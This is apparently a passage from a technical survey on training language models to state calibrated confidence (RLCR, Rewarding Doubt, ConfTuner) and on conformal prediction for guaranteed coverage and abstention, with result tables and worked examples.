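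Damani and colleagues mainly compared their model with one trained on the same questions with a reward for correctness only. To get this second model's confidence, they ended its response with a sentence asking for a number from 0 to 100. They also trained separate estimators of how likely its answers were to be correct. Two were copies of Qwen2.5-7B that took the question and the worked solution as input, one trained with the log score and the other with the Brier score. Another was a linear probe, which computes a confidence from a weighted sum of the answering model's internal activations. The table shows results on 1,000 HotpotQA questions with both needed paragraphs present, and averages over six unfamiliar datasets.

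| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Unfamiliar accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness-only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| with log-score classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| with Brier classifier | 63.0% | 0.65 | 0.09 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| with linear probe | 63.0% | 0.55 | 0.10 | 53.9% | 0.53 | 0.38 |
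| with answer-token probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR cut the ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03. Its accuracy was 0.9 points lower, within the margin of error of about three points. The correctness-only model gave a confidence of 0.9 or more for almost every answer, whereas the RLCR model used the whole range. The difference was larger on 500 held-out questions with the same mixture of missing evidence as the training data. There, the correctness-only model had an ECE of 0.54 and an AUROC of 0.50, compared with 0.08 and 0.80 for RLCR.

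A reward for abstaining did much less for calibration. Damani and colleagues trained another model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for an error, then told it to answer every question and state its confidence. Its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.31, which is consistent with the limits of a single threshold described in the previous section.

The separate classifiers are closer competitors to RLCR. The log-score classifier reached an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA, and on the questions with missing evidence the classifiers' AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.79 were close to RLCR's 0.80. The classifiers require a second large model in training and in use, but these results show that a developer can get most of the benefit on familiar questions without changing the reward.

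RLCR's advantage was clearer on the unfamiliar datasets, which covered trivia, obscure facts, common sense, two levels of mathematics and graduate science. Its AUROC of 0.68 was well above the 0.60 of the best alternatives, but its ECE was only slightly below the log-score classifier's. Damani and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the advantage: answering and judging the answer can use the same internal representations, the written analysis may help, and the stated confidence has to adapt as the model's answers improve during training.

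The RLCR model's ECE averaged 0.21 but varied widely across datasets. On TriviaQA it was 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the correctness-only model. On SimpleQA, where both models got about 12% right, it was 0.34, compared with 0.88. But on CommonsenseQA, where both got about 91% right, RLCR had the worse ECE, 0.30 compared with 0.09. At 91% accuracy, an ECE of 0.30 must come mostly from underconfidence. The correctness-only model had a low ECE there because it was uniformly confident on an easy dataset, and its AUROC was 0.50, compared with 0.73 for RLCR.

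### Mathematics and other models

For mathematics, Damani and colleagues trained on 15,000 problems from the Big-Math collection. They kept problems with numerical answers, which software can check reliably, and left out those that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved more than 70% of the time. The table averages results over Big-Math and two other mathematics sets, GSM8K and MATH-500.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
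|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 56.1% | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Correctness-only | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| with either classifier | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| RLCR | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| RLCR with warm-up | 72.2% | 0.78 | 0.08 |

RLCR again improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy, but here the classifiers matched its ECE and were better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Part of the problem was that the written analyses tended to be generic remarks that could have followed any solution. Damani and colleagues therefore added a warm-up stage that fine-tuned the model on 500 solutions with step-by-step analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. This raised RLCR's AUROC to the classifiers' level.

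The warm-up lowered accuracy on unfamiliar datasets to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number between the answer tags. Adding a warning about this to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%, so most of the loss came from a formatting habit the model had learned from mathematics.

The method also worked on other models, but the gains varied. Trained on the same HotpotQA data, OLMo-2-7B had an ECE of 0.09 with RLCR and 0.38 with the correctness-only reward. The gain was much smaller for Qwen3-8B, at 0.23 and 0.36. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports that a similar reward failed on a larger Qwen3 model, which it describes as lightly tuned. After 437 training steps on TriviaQA, average confidence was still between 0.91 and 0.93. One possible reason is that, in this kind of training, a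 model learns only from the confidence values it happens to write, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes.

### What the written analysis adds

RLCR changes the reward and also prompts the model to analyze what might be wrong with its answer. To separate the two effects, Damani and colleagues tested the HotpotQA models with and without this analysis.

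| Reward in training | Analysis at test time | Tokens per response | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | yes | 249 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| RLCR | no | 113 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Correctness-only | yes | 224 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Correctness-only | no | 92 | 0.37 | 0.46 |

The reward accounts for most of the improvement. Asking the correctness-only model to examine its doubts lowered its ECE on HotpotQA by only 0.03. The RLCR model kept most of its calibration when it skipped this analysis, and it used fewer than half the tokens. But it had written such analyses throughout training, so the comparison does not show how well a model trained without them would do.

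Another experiment tested whether the analyses contain information about correctness. Damani and colleagues removed the stated confidence from the RLCR model's responses and trained classifiers to predict from the remaining text whether each answer was right. Classifiers with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did better with these responses than with the correctness-only model's responses, which had no analysis. A classifier with 7 billion parameters did about equally well with either. It seems that the analysis helps smaller models by spelling out weak points in a solution that a large enough model can find without it.

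### Contradictory answers

If only one answer to a question can be right, a model's honest probabilities for different answers must total at most 1. A model that answers "Paris" with 0.8 in one sample and "Lyon" with 0.7 in another has assigned a total of 1.5. The scoring rule does not detect this inconsistency because it scores each response separately.

Damani and colleagues sampled several responses per question, averaged the confidence for each distinct answer and added up the averages. The RLCR model's totals clustered around 1 on HotpotQA. On unfamiliar datasets they often exceeded 1, though they were closer to 1 than the correctness-only model's totals. The model can therefore give high confidence to answers that contradict each other. It was more consistent when it analysed the same answer several times, usually giving similar confidence each time.

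A common way to raise accuracy is to sample several responses and choose the most frequent answer. Weighting each vote by the response's stated confidence gave higher average accuracy across HotpotQA and the six unfamiliar datasets than counting votes equally or choosing the most confident response.

### Training only the confidence

RLCR trains the answer and the confidence together. A developer who is satisfied with a model's answers may prefer to train only the confidence, which also removes the incentive to give deliberately wrong answers. Bani-Harouni and colleagues have the model answer the question first, then hold that answer fixed and reward only the confidence the model states next, as a whole number from 0 to 10.

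Their reward is the log score, with q equal to the number divided by ten. They keep q between 0.001 and 0.999 because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The log score is stricter than the Brier score near certainty. A 10 has a higher expected reward than a 9 only when the chance of being right is above about 98%, compared with 95% under the Brier score.

They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA by adding a LoRA adapter, which took seven days on one graphics processor.

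| Method on TriviaQA | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, no training | 0.346 | 0.586 | 63.1% |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.113 | 0.821 | 62.2% |
| Trained probe | 0.019 | 0.817 | 59.3% |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.023 | 0.859 | 63.1% |

Accuracy did not change, and the trained model used only a few extra tokens to state a confidence that was better than the agreement among ten full responses. The probe, a small network that reads the model's internal activations, was just as well calibrated but separated right answers from wrong ones less well. On four other models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, the probe had the lower ECE every time, while Rewarding Doubt had the higher AUROC on three and was nearly equal on Gemma-2-9B. Rewarding Doubt's ECE ranged from 0.026 on Llama-3.1-8B to 0.148 on Qwen-2.5-3B.

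The model trained on TriviaQA transferred well to MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, where its ECE was 0.115, compared with 0.448 before training and 0.210 for the probe. On CommonsenseQA the ECE hardly changed (0.293 against 0.282), but the AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64. Bani-Harouni and colleagues also trained a model on QAMPARI, whose questions have several correct answers, and had it give a confidence for each answer. The ECE fell from 0.532 to 0.082, although the AUROC reached only 0.69.

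Damani and colleagues' version of this approach did less well. They started from the model they had trained only for correctness and applied the Brier score to just the analysis and confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% and the ECE was 0.08, but the AUROC was 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. They suspect that correctness-only training had left the model in a poor state for learning to estimate its uncertainty. Bani-Harouni and colleagues' high AUROCs suggest that the weak result came from the starting model or the data rather than from fixing the answer.

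DCPO, a method described in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), is a compromise between joint training and fixed answers. It applies the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer tokens and the calibration reward only to the confidence tokens, but both rewards still change the same parameters. According to *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), DCPO separates the rewards because the updates that improve accuracy conflict with those that improve calibration. Another variant, *RL-ARC* (2026), keeps RLCR's reward for the answer and also has the model state its confidence in the reasoning.

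### A scoring rule without reinforcement learning

Once the answer is fixed and marked, there is no need to sample a confidence and reward it. The model already gives a probability to every number it might write. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, take the probabilities of the confidence tokens 0 to 100, rescale them to sum to one, and minimise

loss = Σ (probability of writing i) × (y − i/100)²

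where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This tokenized Brier score is the average Brier score the model would get if it drew its confidence at random from those probabilities. For example, a model that gives "90" a probability of 0.6 and "50" a probability of 0.4 has a loss of 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.586 if its answer is wrong.

Li and colleagues prove that the expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right. If that chance is η, always writing i gives an expected loss of (i/100 − η)² + η(1 − η). Spreading probability over several numbers gives a weighted average of their expected losses, which is lowest when all the weight is on the number with the lowest loss. At η = 0.667, that number is 67. If the model wrote 50 half the time and 90 the other half, its average would be 70, but its expected loss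 would be 0.04 higher than if it always wrote 70.

This is also more efficient than reinforcement learning. Every example provides a training signal for all 101 numbers, although the signal is weak for numbers the model almost never writes. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) makes the general point that when the right label is known, training directly on a scoring rule has the same optimum as reinforcement learning but avoids the noise from sampling. That noise may not matter much in practice. In *SanSi* (2026), which trains a model to choose among listed options, reinforcement learning with a reward equivalent to the Brier score gave a lower ECE than supervised training in all three runs, and the accuracies were within a point of each other.

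Li and colleagues needed only 2,000 HotpotQA questions with one response each, and four minutes on four graphics processors. SaySelf, an earlier method that estimates target confidences by sampling, used 90,000 questions with 100 responses each. The table compares each model before and after training, with averages over HotpotQA and four datasets not used in training.

| Model | HotpotQA ECE | Average ECE | Average AUROC |
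|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480 → 0.041 | 0.277 → 0.108 | 0.59 → 0.67 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.677 → 0.103 | 0.439 → 0.188 | 0.52 → 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.631 → 0.421 | 0.378 → 0.287 | 0.62 → 0.69 |

The Qwen result shows that a loss with the right optimum does not guarantee that training will reach it. Training also lowered accuracy somewhat, because changing the parameters to improve the confidence can change the answers too. Llama's fell from 36.2% to 33.2% on HotpotQA and from 71.1% to 66.8% on StrategyQA, a set of questions that require several unstated steps.

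Li and colleagues also tested whether the Llama model draws on its own answer when it states its confidence. Its average ECE was 0.177 when it had to state its confidence before answering and 0.108 when it answered first, so seeing the answer helped. In another test, they left the language model unchanged and trained only a linear layer on its final internal activations. The better of two versions had an average ECE of 0.131, so most of the information was already in those activations.

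In another test, the Llama model learned to rate GPT-4o's answers. Its average ECE was 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence, and its AUROC was slightly higher. Llama had no access to GPT-4o's internal activations, so at least some of what a model learns from this training must be how to recognize hard questions and answers that look wrong, rather than how to read its own internal state.

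### Several answers with a probability each

A single answer with a confidence of 0.4 doesn't show how the remaining 0.6 is divided among other answers. A doctor, for example, would want to know which other illnesses are plausible and how likely each one is. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends RLCR so that the model gives K different answers in one response, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average Brier score of the K confidences.

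With three answers, an answer that has probability p of being right and an honest confidence contributes

p − p(1 − p)/3 = (2p + p²)/3

to the expected reward. This rises with p, so the best policy is to list the three likeliest answers with honest probabilities. With one answer, the same calculation gives p² again. A response earns nothing if two of its answers are the same or, on questions with only one right answer, if the confidences add up to more than 1.

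Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers per problem on three kinds of task. DDXPlus describes patients and lists reasonable diagnoses for each, MBPP contains short programming problems with more than one correct solution, and the HotpotQA questions again had evidence missing. The table compares this model with one trained using ordinary RLCR, which gave three separate responses to each problem.

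| Dataset | Method | Accuracy of top answer | ECE of top answer | Tokens for three answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | RLCR, one answer | 55% | 0.02 | 1,378 |
| DDXPlus | RLCR, three answers | 43% | 0.01 | 510 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR, one answer | 17% | 0.13 | 1,782 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR, three answers | 19% | 0.31 | 622 |
| MBPP | RLCR, one answer | 27% | 0.53 | 518 |
| MBPP | RLCR, three answers | 48% | 0.37 | 251 |

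The three-answer model found more correct answers on every dataset and used less than half the tokens, because separate responses repeat much of the same reasoning. On MBPP it produced an average of 1.38 correct programs per set, compared with 0.89. Asking the one-answer model for three answers without training it to do so worked much less well. On DDXPlus, however, the accuracy of the top answer dropped from 55% to 43%, which matters if the user will act on only one diagnosis.

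Calibration got worse on HotpotQA. The model strongly tended to make its three confidences add up to exactly 1, as if one of the answers had to be right. The rule allowed any total up to 1, and fewer than 30% of the sets contained the right answer, so an honest total would usually have been much lower. The model could have learned this by trying lower totals during training, but it did not.

The model's confidences also added up to 1 in a DDXPlus example, where they didn't need to. For a 61-year-old man with a fever who was coughing up blood, the model gave pulmonary embolism 0.45, pneumonia 0.35 and tuberculosis 0.20. The reference listed nine reasonable diagnoses, including pneumonia and tuberculosis but not pulmonary embolism.

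Puri and colleagues compare their answer sets with those of conformal prediction, which also returns several candidates. Their model always returns the three answers it rates most likely, and its training doesn't guarantee how often they will include a correct one.

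## The case for putting a statistical guarantee around the model

A confidence learned in training is an estimate, and its error can change from one set of questions to the next. The RLCR model in the previous section had an ECE of 0.06 on TriviaQA and 0.34 on SimpleQA. Conformal prediction offers a guarantee instead. It uses held-out labelled examples to choose which answers to return. If a developer asks for 90% coverage, the set returned for a new question will contain the right answer at least 90% of the time.

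Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, emphasise that the coverage guarantee holds for any model and any number of held-out examples. The model doesn't have to be calibrated or even accurate, and the developer doesn't need access to its parameters, so conformal prediction also works with closed commercial models. A poor model gets the same coverage as a good one, but its prediction sets are larger.

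The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that reordering the calibration questions and the new question would not change their joint distribution. This holds when all the questions are drawn at random from one pool, but it may fail when the new question is on a subject the calibration questions didn't cover.

### Split conformal prediction step by step

The original form of conformal prediction retrains the model for every candidate answer, which is impractical for a language model. Split conformal prediction needs only one trained model and a separate calibration set of n questions with known answers. It has four steps:

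1. Choose a nonconformity score, a number that is high when an answer looks wrong for its question.
2. Compute the score of the right answer to each calibration question.
3. Sort these scores and take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold, where α is the acceptable error rate and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new question, return every candidate answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

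For multiple-choice questions, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, use a score of one minus the probability that the model gives to the answer. Suppose there are 99 calibration questions and α is 0.1. Then (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the set includes every option with a probability of at least 0.15. Two new questions might then give these results:

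| Question | Model's probabilities | Returned set |
|---|---|---|
| Which planet is closest to the Sun? | Mercury 0.96, Venus 0.02, Earth 0.01, Mars 0.01 | Mercury |
| When did Marie Curie win the Nobel Prize in Chemistry? | 1911 0.41, 1903 0.30, 1908 0.22, 1921 0.07 | 1911, 1903, 1908 |

The size of the set shows how uncertain the model is. A user who needs a single date for Curie's prize knows to look it up and has three candidates to check.

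### Why the right answer is in the set

The proof uses only the ranks of 100 scores, which are the 99 calibration scores and the score of the new question's right answer. For simplicity, it assumes that no two are equal. Under exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. If its rank is 90 or lower, at most 89 calibration scores lie below it, so it cannot exceed the 90th smallest of them, and the right answer is in the set. If its rank is 91 or higher, the right answer is left out. The coverage is therefore exactly 90%.

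In general, the coverage is ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α and less than 1/(n + 1) above it. Tied scores can only raise the coverage. The guarantee holds however good the model is and whatever the score measures, provided the developer fixed both before looking at the calibration data.

The "+ 1" in the formula accounts for the new question. It makes the rule slightly stricter than choosing a threshold that covers 90% of the calibration questions, so the conformal threshold covers 90 of the 99, or 90.9%. The correction has a larger effect when there are very few calibration questions. A 90% guarantee needs at least nine, and a 99% guarantee needs at least 99. With fewer, the formula gives a position past the end of the list of scores, so the threshold is infinite and the set contains every possible answer.

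The 90% is also an average over the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. With 99 questions, coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about three percentage points, so a developer could easily end up with 86%. With 999 questions, the standard deviation is about one point.

The choice of score strongly affects the size of the sets but not the guarantee. In *Learning Optimal Conformal Classifiers*, Stutz, Dvijotham and colleagues (2021) compared scores using the same image classifier on CIFAR-100, a collection of images in 100 classes, with a target of 99% coverage. The score in the example above gave sets of 10.6 labels on average. Adaptive prediction sets, which score a label by adding up the probabilities from the most likely label down to that one, averaged 16.6 labels.

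### Coverage and calibration

Calibration compares confidence with accuracy at each confidence level, whereas coverage is the share of answer sets, across all questions, that contain the right answer. The target share is chosen in advance. A 90% guarantee applies to the average, so a particular set can be more or less likely than that to contain the right answer. Suppose that half of a model's sets have one answer and contain the right one 98% of the time, while the other half have three answers and contain it 82% of the time. Average coverage is 90%, but a user who was 90% confident in every set would be underconfident about the first group and overconfident about the second.

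A procedure can also have perfect coverage without giving the user any information, for example by returning all four options for a randomly chosen 90% of questions and an empty set for the rest. This example is adapted from Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*. Average set size is therefore as important to a report of coverage as AUROC is to a report of calibration error.

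Conformal prediction does compute a number for each candidate, the p-value

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1),

and the set contains every candidate whose p-value exceeds α. If 17 of the 99 calibration scores are at least 0.78, the score of "1908" in the Curie question, its p-value is 0.18. That is not an 18% chance of being right, and the p-values of the four dates need not add up to 1. *Large-scale probabilistic predictors with and without guarantees of validity* (2015) notes that probabilities have an advantage here, because one can combine them with the costs and benefits of each action to make a decision.

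Venn–Abers predictors, which Vovk and Petej introduced in *Venn-Abers predictors* (2012), use exchangeability to produce probabilities. They rely on isotonic regression, which groups answers of similar confidence and gives each group its observed accuracy, while ensuring that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. The procedure adds the new answer to the calibration answers, marks it wrong, fits the regression and reads off the new answer's value. It then marks the answer right and repeats the fit. The two values form an interval. If both fits group the new answer with the same 19 calibration answers, 14 of them right, the interval runs from 14/20 to 15/20, or 0.70 to 0.75. If the group has only four others, three of them right, it runs from 0.60 to 0.80. The interval is wider when there are fewer comparable calibration answers, and *Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes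 its width as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

One end of the interval is perfectly calibrated, assuming only that the answers are exchangeable. One of the two marks must be correct, and with that mark the new answer is one of n + 1 exchangeable answers. The new answer is equally likely to be any member of its group, so its fitted value, the share of right answers in that group, is the probability that it is right. Nobody knows which end is calibrated until someone checks the answer, but with plenty of calibration data this hardly matters because the two ends nearly coincide.

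Angelopoulos and colleagues also prove a guarantee for a simpler method, which sorts n labelled answers into K confidence bins and reports each bin's accuracy as the new confidence. The expected ECE is at most √(K/2n), which is 0.07 for ten bins and 1,000 answers. Lowering the bound to 0.02 would take 12,500 answers, although the actual error will often be much lower than the bound.

### Open-ended answers

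A multiple-choice question has a short list of candidates, but nobody can score every text that a model might write. Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, instead sample answers one at a time until the set is likely to contain an acceptable one. If every sample independently had a 30% chance of being acceptable, seven samples would be enough for 90% coverage, because the chance that all seven fail is 0.7⁷, or 8%. In practice the chance is unknown and differs between questions, so the procedure sets three thresholds from calibration data:

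- It rejects a sample whose estimated quality is too low.
- It rejects a sample that is too similar to one already in the set.
- It stops when a confidence score for the whole set is high enough, or after 20 samples.

With three thresholds there is no single list of scores to sort, so Quach and colleagues use a method called Learn Then Test. It tries many combinations of thresholds on the calibration questions, counts how often each combination produces a set with no acceptable answer, and tests whether so few failures could be luck. Suppose the target failure rate is 30% and there are 100 calibration questions. A combination whose true failure rate was 30% would have 20 or fewer failures less than 2% of the time, so 20 failures are good evidence that a combination meets the target. But 25 failures are not good evidence, because a combination with a true failure rate of 30% would have 25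 or fewer 16% of the time.

The procedure corrects for the number of threshold combinations tested, then picks the one that gives the smallest sets and wastes the fewest samples. With 95% probability over the choice of calibration data, the chosen thresholds meet the target rate on new questions. This addresses the problem of an unlucky calibration set described above.

Quach and colleagues tested the procedure on trivia questions with LLaMA-13B, on news summaries and on chest X-ray reports. Averaged over 100 trials, failure rates never exceeded the target. On trivia, stopping rules that used the model's token probabilities produced sets less than half as large, on average across targets, as those from taking a fixed number of samples. On the longer texts, taking a fixed number produced sets of about the same size but wasted more samples. Taking a fixed number needs no token probabilities,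 so it works with any service that lets a user draw repeated samples.

The guarantee has two limits in this setting. First, if a model produces no acceptable answer in 20 samples for 15% of questions, no thresholds can give more than 85% coverage, and the procedure finds no valid setting for a higher target. Second, the guarantee depends on how the automatic grader labels answers. A news summary passed if its word overlap with a human summary reached a certain level, so a summary with one wrong name could pass.

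*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) uses a design closer to ordinary split conformal prediction. The method draws a fixed number of candidate answers, scores each one with a separate verifier model, and keeps those that pass a cut-off. A calibration question's score is the best verifier score among its correct candidates, because the set contains a correct answer exactly when the candidate with that score passes. This reduces each question to one number again, so the rank argument applies directly.

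### From a set to a rule for abstaining

A set of three dates is little use to a program that needs one, so a developer may want the model to answer only when answering is safe. The simplest rule is to answer when the set contains exactly one candidate and abstain otherwise.

A developer can also calibrate abstention directly by changing the nonconformity score. Each calibration question gets a score of zero if the model's answer was right, and a score equal to the model's confidence if it was wrong. The developer sets the threshold as before and lets the model answer a new question only if its confidence is above that threshold. The new question's score can exceed the threshold only if the model answers and is wrong, so by the rank argument the model gives a wrong answer at most a fraction α of the time. With 999 calibration questions and α at 5%, the threshold is the 950th smallest score,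 and the model was wrong with confidence above it on at most 49 of the questions.

Both rules limit wrong answers as a share of all questions, not as a share of the questions answered. With a 5% limit, up to 10% of the model's answers could be wrong if it answers half the questions, and up to 50% if it answers a tenth of them. A user who sees only the answers will care about the error rate among those answers, which the developer must measure separately.

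Methods also differ in how they count an abstention. In Ye and colleagues' method, the model abstains when no candidate passes the cut-off. The empty set counts as a failure of coverage, so a model that often has no good answer may be unable to reach the target. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) treats abstaining as always correct, so any target is attainable. But a model that always abstained would also meet the target, so this error rate means little without the share of questions answered.

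Emmenegger and colleagues return one response rather than a set. A second language model rates each claim in a response, and the product of the ratings is the response's score. The method samples only from responses whose score passes a threshold, with abstention as an extra response that always passes. Abstention starts with a small probability, which grows as fewer of the model's own responses pass. If it starts at 5% and 8 of 20 sampled responses pass, the chance of abstaining is

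0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.4) = 0.12.

If no sampled response passes the threshold, the model abstains. The calibration data determine how high the threshold must be to keep the error rate at the target. In tests on biographies and mathematics problems, this method gave more useful responses than deleting doubtful claims from finished text, with the same statistical guarantee. The finite-sample guarantee applies when the response is chosen from a pool of samples. For sampling directly from the model, Emmenegger and colleagues prove that the error rate converges to the pool's as the number of samples grows.

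Their analysis also relates the approach to the training methods in the previous section. If each rating were a calibrated probability that the claim is true given that the earlier claims are true, the product of the ratings would be the probability that the whole response is correct. A threshold of 0.9 on that product would then keep errors below 10% without any calibration data. The ratings are far from calibrated, so the method must find the threshold from labelled examples.

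### Training a model to give smaller sets

Standard training does not account for the conformal procedure that later turns the model's probabilities into prediction sets. Stutz and colleagues' conformal training includes the size of those sets in the training loss. At every step, it splits the batch in half, computes a threshold from one half, builds sets for the other half and adjusts the model's parameters to make those sets smaller.

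The difficulty is that an option is either in the set or not. A tiny change in its probability usually makes no difference to the size of the set, so training gets no signal. Conformal training therefore replaces the yes-or-no decision with a degree of membership between 0 and 1,

membership = 1 / (1 + e^(−(p − τ)/T)),

where p is the option's probability, τ is the cut-off and T controls how gradual the change is. With the cut-off of 0.15 from the Curie example and T at 0.05, the four dates have memberships of 0.99, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.17. The total is 2.92, close to the actual set size of three, and it changes smoothly with the probabilities. Sorting has the same problem, so a smooth approximation to sorting replaces the exact quantile. The loss penalises only the part of the total above 1, so the model has no reason to shrink a set that already has one answer. An optional term rewards including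 the right label.

The smoothing breaks the exact guarantee during training, but this doesn't affect the final guarantee. After training, the developer discards the training thresholds and runs ordinary split conformal prediction on fresh labelled data. The model is fixed by then, so the rank argument applies as it would to any other model. Reusing the training examples would make the threshold too strict and coverage too low, because a model tends to give its training labels higher probabilities than it gives the right labels of new examples.

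Stutz and colleagues tested the method on images with a target of 99% coverage. The table shows the average number of labels per set with standard training and with conformal training that included the optional term. "Probability score" is the score from the worked example, and "adaptive score" adds up probabilities starting with the most likely label.

| Dataset | Classes | Probability score | Adaptive score |
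|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 2.23 → 2.11 | 2.50 → 2.14 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 2.05 → 1.67 | 2.36 → 1.72 |
| EMNIST | 52 | 2.66 → 2.49 | 4.23 → 2.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 2.93 → 2.84 | 3.30 → 2.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 10.63 → 10.44 | 16.62 → 12.73 |

Conformal training shrank the prediction sets in every case, but often only slightly with the probability score, the better of the two scores. On the two datasets with the most classes, using the probability score without conformal training gave smaller sets than conformal training with the adaptive score. The gains on the CIFAR datasets may be small because Stutz and colleagues trained only a final layer on top of a fixed network. When they trained whole networks from scratch, accuracy could fall by 2% to 6% even as the sets got smaller. Training also failed on MNIST with batches of 100, which leave only 50 examples for setting the threshold,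 fewer than the 99 that a 99% guarantee requires.

Conformal training can also control which labels appear together. A doctor might not want a set that mixes harmless conditions with serious ones, since it could cause needless alarm. On CIFAR-100, Stutz and colleagues penalised sets that included natural things when the true label was a human-made object. The share of such sets fell from 40% to 16%, but the average set grew to 16.5 labels, compared with fewer than 11 in the main experiments.

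Conformal training would do little for a model that gave the true probabilities, because including the labels with the highest true probabilities already gives the smallest sets for a given average coverage. It helps when a model cannot get all its probabilities right, by concentrating on the errors that affect set size. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng, 2026) applies it to language models, but trains only a small scorer that decides which claims in a solution to keep. The language model stays unchanged, so the results do not show whether conformal training would damage its other abilities.

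### Average coverage and coverage for each question

The main objection to conformal prediction is that it guarantees coverage only on average. A model with 90% coverage overall could have 100% on the easiest four-fifths of questions and 50% on the rest, and people tend to need help most with hard questions. Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor who predicts how much a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The predictions could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25.

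An ideal method would guarantee 90% coverage for every question. Vladimir Vovk, and later Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that no useful method can do this without assumptions about the data. Suppose a method did guarantee it for four-option questions, and take a new question that is almost certainly not in the calibration set. The calibration data would look the same whichever option was right, so the method must include each option at least 90% of the time. The average set would then contain at least 3.6 of the four options. For numerical predictions, such as blood pressure, the interval would have infinite expected length. The result applies when inputs almost never repeat, which is roughly true of long prompts.

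Barber and colleagues asked whether a method could offer a weaker guarantee that covers every group above a certain size. A method can do this trivially by making its overall error rate low enough. If it misses the right answer on 2% of all questions, and every miss falls in one group that makes up a fifth of the questions, that group's error rate is still only 10%. Barber and colleagues proved that, for numerical predictions, no method can do essentially better than this. To guarantee 95% coverage for every group that contains at least a tenth of the patients, a doctor would need intervals about as wide as those for 99.5% coverage overall.

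A developer can address this by choosing the groups in advance, such as school subjects, and computing a separate threshold for each. The rank argument then holds within each group. In the example above, the easy questions would get smaller sets, the hard ones larger sets, and both would have 90% coverage. If groups overlap, Barber and colleagues' method uses the largest threshold among the groups that contain the question. But each group needs its own calibration data. Keeping the coverage of each of 16 school subjects within about a percentage point of the target would take roughly 16,000 labelled questions. The developer must also be able to tell which group a question belongs to before seeing the answer, and the method doesn't protect groups that nobody thought of.

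Other methods adjust the threshold to each prompt. Rubashevskii and colleagues train a small network to predict from the prompt how high the nonconformity score is likely to be, and divide the actual score by the prediction. They then calibrate as usual on separate data, so average coverage holds even if the network predicts badly. With a single threshold for Mistral-7B's texts about inventions and landmarks, coverage was too high for inventions and too low for landmarks. The adjustment brought coverage close to the target for both, though the theory guarantees only the average.

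Ye and colleagues go further and guarantee weighted-average coverage under any non-negative weighting of the questions built from a chosen set of features, such as how poorly the verifier rates the candidates on average. The threshold is a function of the same features. They tested the method with Llama-3-8B on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), with five candidates per problem, and on TriviaQA. The "worst group" is the one with the lowest coverage among five difficulty levels for GSM8K and two groups for TriviaQA.

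| Method | GSM8K coverage (target 95%) | Worst group | Answers per set | TriviaQA coverage (target 70%) | Worst group | Answers per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked candidate only | 96.4% | 86.5% | 1.00 | 73.4% | 55.9% | 1.00 |
| Single threshold | 95.1% | 79.9% | 4.73 | 69.5% | 49.3% | 0.90 |
| Learned threshold, no conformal correction | 94.9% | 88.5% | 4.01 | 69.5% | 68.7% | 0.97 |
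| Ye and colleagues, shortened sets | 94.8% | 88.5% | 2.35 | 68.4% | 62.8% | 0.88 |
| Ye and colleagues, full sets | 95.2% | 88.8% | 4.59 | 70.0% | 69.2% | 0.99 |

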